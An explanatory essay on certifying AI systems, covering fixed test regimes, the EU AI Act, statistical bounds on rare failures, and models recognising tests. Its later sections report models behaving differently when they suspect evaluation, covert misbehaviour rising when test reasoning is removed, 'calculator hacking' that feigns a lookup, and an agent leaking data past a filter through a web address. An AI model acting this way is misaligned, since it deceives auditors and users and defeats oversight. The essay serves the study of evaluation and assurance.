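# AI certification and untested conditions: what a fixed test leaves out and the governance options

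## What a certificate for an AI system says

A certificate for an AI system is a formal statement by a developer, an auditor or a public authority that the system met stated requirements when it was assessed. The assessor usually gives the system tasks, scores the results against a pass mark and checks the paperwork. Once the system is in use, people put it in situations that no tester tried. Regulators, buyers and anyone the system deals with have an interest in how far they can rely on the certificate in those situations. Proposals to address this include certificates that cover only the tested conditions and lapse when the system changes, wider access for auditors, release in stages, and duties to disclose what the testers left out.

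People disagree about who may issue a certificate. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, defines certification narrowly, as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance. This excludes most assessments of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, because developers mostly approve those models based on their own test reports, sometimes with an outside evaluation attached. Buyers and officials rely on these reports much as they would on a certificate, so a wider definition that includes them is more useful.

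Suppose a retailer wants a customer-service agent, a language model that talks to customers and can act through software tools. Before launch, an auditor tests it in English, in conversations of a few turns, with one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds. The test regime is the fixed set of tasks, settings, scoring rules and pass marks that the certificate is based on. Here it might consist of 500 scripted conversations, a rule for scoring each one as acceptable or not, and a pass mark of 95 per cent. The agent passes. A year later the retailer runs it in nine languages with ten tools, and some customers talk to it for an hour.

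The agent's behavioural range is everything it would do, observed or not, across all the conditions it could meet in use. The tested region is the set of conditions that the regime sampled, in this case short conversations in English with two tools. The untested region is every other condition that could occur in use. It includes a complaint in Polish, and a request that needs both the refund tool and a new tool for changing a customer's address, a combination that a thief would look for.

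The untested region grows quickly as a system gains tools and languages. Two tools allow eight different sequences of three tool calls. Ten tools allow 1,000, and across nine languages that makes 9,000. These counts don't measure how often each combination occurs. Most customers may still write in English about a refund, in which case the test covers most of the traffic but less than a thousandth of the combinations. That is reassuring only if most of the potential harm is also in the common cases, and it may not be.

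### From a test result to "it is safe"

The road from the auditor's test to the public's confidence has four steps:

1. In 485 of 500 scripted English conversations, with two tools, the scorers judged the agent's conduct acceptable.
2. That is 97 per cent, which exceeds the pass mark of 95.
3. The auditor states that this version of the agent met the requirement on the date of the assessment.
4. Buyers and the public conclude that the agent is safe.

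Step 1 is an observation. Step 2 is arithmetic, plus a decision that somebody made earlier about how many failures to tolerate. The pass mark does not distinguish between kinds of failure, either: the fifteen bad conversations could be fifteen rude replies or fifteen refunds to the wrong person. Step 3 adds a signature and a date, provided the auditor words it narrowly. (An auditor who writes "handles refunds safely" has already gone beyond the test.)

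The change from "passed these tests" to "is safe" normally happens at step 4, which extends a finding about the past and a sample of conditions (step 3) to the future and the agent's whole range of behaviour. This requires several assumptions that the auditor in the example did not check. One is that the agent behaves in Polish with ten tools much as it did in English with two. Another is that it treats customers as it treated the testers, which may be false if the model can tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness). The reader must also assume that neither the agent nor its use has changed since the assessment, and that the pass mark was strict enough for the harm at stake.

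People who run such tests are also wary of generalising from the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is hard to ensure that results are very informative beyond the specific settings of the test. He still thinks evaluations have given fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing so for some very long-term goal. This claim concerns one particular behaviour and is much narrower than a claim that the systems are safe.

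Much of the value of certification depends on step 4, so careless readers are not the only reason it happens. NTIA expects a rigorous voluntary scheme to help buyers navigate the market. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) likewise found that firms seek voluntary certificates for competitive advantage, and that these certificates improve consumers' trust. It drew on interviews by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with experts from aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other fields. A buyer who kept every qualification in mind would have to study the test regime, and a buyer with the time and skill to do that hardly needs the certificate. Better small print will therefore have a limited effect.

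### Products, processes and reports

In the example, the auditor examined the agent itself, which is product certification. Other certificates cover the organisation that makes or runs the product. The main one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard was still awaiting approval when CDEI wrote about it in July 2023, and the standards bodies published it later that year. An auditor certifying a company against it examines how the company works and does not have to talk to the company's agent.

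*Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, published by the International Accreditation Forum and the standards body ISO, explains that a food-safety management certificate does not mean that anyone has certified the food, that the company will never have to recall a product, or that the certifier has verified full compliance with the law. Similarly, a retailer cannot learn from a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate how the supplier's AI agent handles a refund in Polish. The process certificate does have one advantage over the product test, because a company with a working procedure for reviewing changes is more likely to notice that the agent has gone from two tools to ten.

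An evaluation report need not contain a pass mark. The evaluator describes the tests and results and leaves the verdict to the reader. This is more candid than a bare pass, but readers must then do steps 2 and 3 themselves, and they may have no idea what score would be good enough.

### What exists in 2026

The most developed legal scheme is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. A conformity assessment demonstrates whether something, such as a product, process or service, fulfils specified requirements, a definition that Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) take from an older EU regulation in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law already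 requires an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

Often, no outside examiner will assess an AI system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) assesses its own system for every Annex III use except biometrics. A provider of a biometric system may also do so if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Even on this stricter route, the examination covers both process and product, through the provider's quality management and its technical documentation. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with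 the AI Act's requirements added.

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If a notified body issues a certificate, it is valid for up to five years for regulated products and up to four years for Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* summary.

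Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body but write in their own name, object to how the Act borrows from product law. An AI component counts as high-risk only if the product containing it already needs third-party assessment, and legislators did not choose which products need that assessment based on risks specific to AI. The Act requires no conformity assessment for systems that are not high-risk. An ordinary retail customer-service agent would normally be one of these, so the certificate in the example would be voluntary.

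None of this binds high-risk providers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities. This fits a pattern CDEI found in other industries, where certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature because standards and assessment methods had to come first. The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional certification as long as the design stays the same, even if the customers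 or circumstances change.

General-purpose models have no comparable certificate. Their providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement began a year later. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet these duties. But the Omnibus states that such codes have limited legal effect and do not give a presumption of conformity, which is the authorities' assumption that a company following an official standard complies with the law.

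Two kinds of document take the place of a certificate: the outside evaluation and the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model and that often includes test results. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how the developer reached its results, and that no law requires developers to use outside evaluators, though one nonprofit is pressing for legislation on independent verification organisations. In September 2026 executives of six large AI companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard defines a rigorous audit.

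Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of their work. It gives 20 business days as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, cut the scope of its assessment, and got four days. We know this only because SecureBio disclosed it, and a reader could not tell from the results alone.

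### Capabilities that the rules miss

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes this gap more generally, for any rules that govern a system's actions. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, distinguishes two boundaries. One encloses everything the system can do, given its tools and connections, and the other encloses everything that the rules, filters and monitors cover. Different teams draw the two boundaries at different times, so they seldom coincide. McCann calls the area where they overlap governed capability. Where the system can act but no rule applies, its capability is ungoverned, which McCann calls risk. McCann uses the word "theater" for rules about things the system cannot do.

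In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent takes sensitive data from the database, writes it into a web address and opens that address in the browser, so the data never passes through the filter. The filter also searches email subject lines for credit card numbers, even though this agent has no access to any.

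The analogy fits the retailer's agent if we replace rules with tests. Eight of the agent's ten tools lie outside the test regime. If the auditor had also run many image-generation tests on an agent that only writes text, the passes would have lengthened the report without making the agent safer. McCann worries about this false sense of coverage. The analogy makes tests look slightly stronger than they are, because a working rule blocks an action every time it applies, while a test only samples what the system does.

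McCann also calculates how gaps in coverage add up. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the routes by which a system can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions falls outside its coverage is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63 per cent after 100 actions and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. This assumes that each action has the same, independent chance of landing in the gap, which is false of an agent that issues the same sort of refund all day. Not every uncovered action is harmful, either. The calculation is still useful because 99 per cent coverage can seem nearly complete.

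McCann proposes building systems in which the program can only request an action, and a single checkpoint either performs it or refuses. The two boundaries then coincide by design. McCann's argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. McCann infers that nobody can fully close the gap by predicting behaviour. This seems right for arbitrary programs, but the theorem does not rule out proofs about one particular program, and McCann grants that it may not apply to deliberately restricted languages. McCann also acknowledges that the checkpoint enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. It can verify that the agent has permission to issue refunds, but that does not establish whether a particular customer deserves one. An auditor could certify the complete list of possible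 actions, which is useful, but would still need tests to find out how well the agent chooses among them.

### The case for fixed tests

When two agents face the same tasks under the same scoring rules, a difference in their scores is at least some evidence that the agents differ. Letting examiners try whatever they like is one response to what a fixed test leaves out, but it would weaken this evidence considerably, because a difference in scores might then reflect only a difference between examiners.

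Developers also gain from knowing the requirements before they build. The European Union's legislators found that delays in standards and assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They want common standards partly to avoid duplicate testing and lower the cost, especially for small companies. A single test that many firms reuse is cheaper than a new investigation of each product. Cost can also be an argument against requiring certificates. NTIA records the fear that mandatory certification would protect established companies that can afford it from start-ups that may not be able to.

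Another argument for a fixed test is equal treatment. An examiner who is free to choose the tests can be harder on one company than on another, and a powerful company can bargain over them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to the people who evaluate them. A rule that fixed the length and content of every evaluation would prevent companies from negotiating either.

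Equal treatment requires every company to face the same procedure, and comparability requires tests that match in content and difficulty, but neither requires developers to see the questions in advance. School examiners meet both requirements by publishing a syllabus and writing a new exam each year, though they must show that each exam is as hard as the last. Reusing one published test takes less work, but it lets developers prepare only for that test.

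## How much a passed test says about untested conditions

Fifteen of the retailer's 500 test conversations went badly. Suppose none of the fifteen involved a refund to the wrong person. The auditor then has 500 trials without that failure, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it could occur in conversations like those in the test.

### What a clean run rules out

Call the agent's failure rate p. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that the agent gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

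p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 500 clean conversations are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent, or one wrong refund in about 167 conversations.

With 3,000 clean tests the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. That sounds low, but if people use the system 10 million times a day, it allows 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far smaller, or zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day at that volume, the auditor would need about 30 million clean tests. (The same arithmetic can set the size of each stage in a gradual release.)

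The 95 per cent means that an auditor who always calculates limits this way will set them too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, that the scorer catches every failure and that the system behaves the same way with testers as with customers. If the 500 conversations are 50 scripts with ten small variations each, the effective sample may be closer to 50, and the limit closer to 6 per cent. If the scorer catches only half of the failures, the limit roughly doubles. The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by expected traffic in the same way, and compares a count of harmful answers alone with one that adds failures to refuse and another that also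 adds gibberish.

If two systems both pass a test with zero failures, the test also cannot show which one fails less often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a small language model (trained it further on chosen examples) to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information about them. In 2,000 runs, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically failed, so the test could not show whether the extra training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

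The best-known application of the zero-failure bound is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

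That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test for them. Road testing can therefore measure how often common failures happen reasonably well, but it can hardly measure the rate of fatal ones, and safer cars need even more miles of testing.

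In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list calls the calculation unrealistic because any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in a car's safety before it drives a mile. The useful question is then how much the driving adds to that confidence. This correction is fair and applies to AI systems in general. But the contributor still finds strong claims hard to prove, and how much confidence safe driving can justify depends heavily on how much was justified beforehand.

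### Use outside the tested region

All of this concerns the tested region. Let q be the share of use that falls outside it. The tests put no limit on the failure rate there, so in the worst case every one of those uses fails, and the overall rate is

(1 − q)p + q.

With p = 0.1 per cent and q = 2 per cent, the worst-case failure rate is about 2.1 per cent, and the untested 2 per cent of use accounts for about 95 per cent of it. At 10 million uses a day, that is about 210,000 failures instead of 10,000. More tests of the same kind would barely reduce it. Three million clean tests would cut p to 0.0001 per cent, but the worst case would still be slightly above 2 per cent.

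An agent that handles refunds well in English is unlikely to fail every Polish customer. If the failure rate in the untested region is r, the overall rate is (1 − q)p + qr. In the example, when r is 5 per cent, the untested 2 per cent of use produces about as many failures as the other 98 per cent could. To improve on the worst-case figure, an auditor has to learn something about r or reduce q.

The value of q can also be hard to know. The retailer can count its Polish conversations after launch but has to guess beforehand. Because q measures traffic, a rare combination of tools used by a thief barely raises it, no matter how large the losses are.

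### Too many combinations

Testing more conditions shrinks q, but this stops working once conditions combine, because there are too many combinations to test. Suppose the auditor lists twelve things that vary in use, such as language, conversation length and attached tools, and allows five settings for each. That makes 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. Even 10,000 tests would cover at most about 0.004 per cent of them.

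The Australian government's testing guidance for its agencies, *Statement 26*, accepts that full coverage may not be viable and suggests combinatorial testing, which uses a manageable sample of the possible combinations. A common version is pairwise testing, in which any two settings of different conditions occur together in at least one test, such as Polish with the refund tool, Polish with a long conversation, and a long conversation with the refund tool. Twelve conditions with five settings each form 66 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,650. Each test covers 66 of these, so the tester needs at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

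This is far fewer than 244 million tests, but it assumes that most failures need no more than two particular settings. A pairwise suite can miss a failure that needs three. For example, the agent might send money to a thief only when it has the refund tool and the address tool and the conversation is so long that it has lost track of who the customer is. There are 27,500 combinations of three settings, and 50 tests can cover at most 40 per cent of them. If the auditor chose all 10,000 tests for this purpose, they could cover every combination of three or four settings. The tests would catch failures that need five or more settings only by chance.

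Language models are harder to test because the same input can produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next. *Statement 26* warns that a single run may not be enough to decide whether such a system passes. If a pair of settings causes a failure one time in a hundred, a single test of that pair will usually miss it. Pairwise testing also can't cover a condition that nobody listed. Because a pairwise suite deliberately gives rare combinations as much attention as common ones, its pass rate can't be used to estimate how often the system will fail in use.

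### A certificate with a number in it

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want certificates to state a failure rate. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require high-risk systems to be safe without specifying how often a system may fail. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a perturbation domain, ε. The domain is the range of input variation, such as camera noise or different phrasing, within which the system must behave properly. The developer must then show statistically that the failure rate within ε is no higher than δ.

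This has the advantage of separating a value judgement from a measurement. Someone has to decide in public how many failures are tolerable, and anyone with black-box access, which only allows sending inputs and reading outputs, can repeat the measurement.

The measurement uses an existing method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which works on one input at a time:

1. Take an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and generate many random variations of it within ε.
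2. Run each variation through the neural network and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross the threshold that counts as a failure.

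Step 4 takes RoMA beyond the zero-failure bound by using near misses to estimate a failure rate, even if no variation has failed. An extension, gRoMA, repeats the procedure for a random sample of inputs in one category, say "pedestrian detected", and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

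Levy and Perl report a comparison of RoMA's estimates with exact calculations for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. The estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Their main and much more ambitious example is the camera system of an automatic emergency brake, for which they adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion operating hours. They divide this limit, δ, among three causes of failure: glare, a scratched lens and the electronic noise of an ageing sensor. They weight each cause by how often the car meets it, and the total, Σ ωᵢ P(failure | εᵢ), must not exceed δ. Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1. A scratched lens is more likely to cause a failure but occurs less often. If the upper bound on failures is below δ, the system is certified. Levy and Perl call the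 case a proof of concept, and they give no sample size, measured failure rate or verdict.

The sample size would be a serious problem. To get Hoeffding's margin down to 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence, the developer would need ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) images, or about 2.3 billion billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but even the zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion clean trials. The units also don't match, because the budget is per hour and RoMA measures failures per altered image.

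A further weakness is the reliance on a normal distribution. On that curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 variations will rarely include one beyond four. The check in step 3 therefore doesn't cover the part of the tail that the certificate depends on. Language models often fail even this check when the variations are typing errors. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true failure rate in such a case, but that rate was around 6 per cent, so the result is little guide to RoMA's accuracy at one in a billion.

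Levy and Perl also acknowledge that a random sample can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures and that the certificate is invalid for conditions outside ε. Because gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, its average excludes any pedestrian the network misses in a clear photograph. The certificate would therefore describe only how robust the network's correct answers are, and the authority would need a separate figure for its accuracy.

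### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to learn from near misses in language models. An ordinary test runs each query once and records whether the answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues measure a query's elicitation probability, the share of answers that would be harmful if the query were repeated many times. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred may both pass an ordinary test.

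They then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the set of queries grows. They give each query a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where p is now the elicitation probability. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ should fall along a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set.

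They tried this on Claude models, using machine-written queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast may still help a developer who would otherwise know only that the test found no failures.

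The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data, which Jones and colleagues checked for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. It also depends on the queries in deployment coming from the same distribution as those in the test. They say they did not study what happens when this is false, for example because attackers adapt or people find new uses for the model. The method therefore extends a result to more uses of the same sort but does not reduce q.

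Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a great many samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the elicitation probabilities themselves with fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, and collect harmful answers from that version, where they are common. They then weight each answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

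They also found that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that would produce a harmful answer if repeated many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Reichherzer and colleagues use two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. They progressively reverse the change that the training made until failures are frequent enough to count. From these failures they estimate how fast the rate changes, then extrapolate back to the model as released. In 37 of 41 cases the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled runs, provided that the trend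 near the measurement continued all the way back to the released model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They sample from it and shift effort towards partial answers that its internal activity suggests will lead to the failure.

An auditor with only black-box access cannot use any of these three methods. Each method also estimates how often a predefined failure occurs on a preselected set of prompts, so better estimates improve p but do not shrink the untested region.

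Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, work on q instead. At OpenAI, they took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations and compared their forecasts with what happened after several GPT-5-series models were released.

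For content that the models should not produce, the researchers also had results from a more traditional test that used a fixed set of difficult prompts. The extremism results show that such a test can miss large changes in behaviour. Four successive models all scored 0.0 per cent unsafe, while the rate of extremist replies in actual use went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then down to 0.8 and up to 4.6. When the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

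For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and that old conversations may not expose risks that come with new abilities.

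### Do untested cases resemble tested ones?

A developer could object that the worst case does not account for neural networks' ability to generalise, which is what makes them useful. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in English will usually refuse it in Polish as well, even if no one tested the Polish version. If behaviour changes smoothly from one condition to the next, r should be close to p, and an overall failure rate of 2.1 per cent is too pessimistic.

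If untested use fails no more than ten times as often as tested use, the overall limit in the example is 0.12 per cent, only slightly above the 0.1 per cent limit for the tested region. The disagreement is about what multiple the evidence supports.

Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, up to three years before GPT-5.4 came out. For most kinds of misbehaviour, these forecasts were still, on average, within a factor of three of the rates in actual use. The average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent traffic.

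Results for single prompts are much less stable. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but its most dangerous rewording had a 19 per cent chance. Levy and Perl cite related work in which small changes in syntax switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

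The missed forecast for calculator hacking is also evidence against smoothness. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how accurately they could reproduce the tools. These differences were in the software around the model, which an auditor might easily leave off a list of conditions.

These findings are compatible, because an average over 100,000 conversations can be stable while the individual prompts in it vary wildly. Angell and colleagues found this in their data. They used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so almost every request in the larger group had a different wording of the same question in the smaller one. The result supports predictions about new wordings of questions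 already sampled, but does not show that the predictions would hold for new questions.

So smoothness is a reasonable assumption for fairly common failures in ordinary conversation. A multiple of three has some support there, but the 21-fold error for calculator hacking is a reason not to rely on it. Smoothness is a poor assumption when an attacker is searching for a prompt that works, because one is enough, however rarely the system fails on average. For new tools there is little evidence either way. Williams and colleagues say their WildChat result would need separate validation for agents, and the retailer's agent has eight tools that its auditor never saw.

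The auditor can improve the certificate without settling the general question. If 300 tests drawn from the untested 2 per cent of use are all clean, they limit r to about 1 per cent, and the overall worst case falls from 2.1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. Three million more tests in English with two tools would lower it far less. But to draw the 300 tests, someone must know what the untested 2 per cent consists of, and nobody can know that in advance for tools or uses that appear after the assessment.

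## When a system behaves differently because it is being tested

The zero-failure bound assumes that the retailer's agent treats the auditor's scripts the way it treats customers. Suppose instead that its conduct depends on whether it takes a conversation for a test. Let p₁ be its failure rate when it does, and p₀ its failure rate in the same kind of conversation when it doesn't. The agent recognises a share s of the auditor's conversations as tests, and it wrongly takes a share u of its customers for testers. Its failure rates are then

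in the test: s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₀

in use: u·p₁ + (1 − u)·p₀

and the rate in use is higher by (s − u)(p₀ − p₁).

Suppose an agent fails 0.1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real conversations for tests, it fails in 0.29 per cent of tests and 1.81 per cent of real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind only measures the 0.29 per cent more precisely. The agent has about a 23 per cent chance of passing 500 tests without a failure, and the auditor would then report an upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the failure rate, which is a third of the true rate in use.

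The gap is zero if the agent can't tell tests from real use (s = u), or if it can but behaves the same way regardless (p₀ = p₁). The gap can also be negative, because an agent that fails more often when it suspects a test will look worse to the auditor than it is.

After a model detects a test, it has to form some idea of what the test measures before it behaves differently. It has a reason to comply if it infers that the auditor is checking whether it follows instructions, and a reason to refuse if it infers that the auditor is trying to trick it. So p₁ is an average over the model's guesses. Car makers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can pick up a similar habit as a by-product of training.

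### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

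In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On ordinary chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, while people scored 0.81. The models noticed formatting and synthetic web pages, and some named the benchmark. They also guessed "test" too often, so u is not zero.

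*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) refined the method and applied it to twelve models, using 746 transcripts that included tests from recent system cards. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the conversation felt natural or planned, and its score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, the newest model did best.

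They also found a flaw in earlier measurements. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores on real-use transcripts, and could change which model appeared best at spotting tests.

Smaller models are worse at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Only 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. Size helped a little, but instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, helped much more.

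Some of these models were mostly recognising a format. When Nayan and colleagues used transcripts in which real requests could look like benchmark questions and tests could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622. The score for one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508. An auditor can remove this cue by varying the format, but a fixed test regime makes that harder.

All of these scores come from asking the model. A model that can identify a test when asked may never do so unprompted, and s depends on what it does unprompted. Li and colleagues treat unprompted recognition as a separate matter and do not try to measure it.

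### A gap in the unexpected direction

The main concern about evaluation awareness is that models will behave better in tests than in use. Some evidence of this emerged in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test simply reminded the model of its principles.

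Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, got a similar result with an OpenAI model. When its researchers removed the model's reasoning about evaluation, covert misbehaviour increased, according to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

On 3 November 2026 OpenAI published a study with the opposite result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in comparable cases from real use. The test checks whether an agent respects a warning it comes across in the middle of a long task. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los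 evalúan* (2026).

In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases. But their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.1 per cent over all runs. When it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. The low figure is understandable, because an agent should ignore planted instructions, and a warning in a file can look like one.

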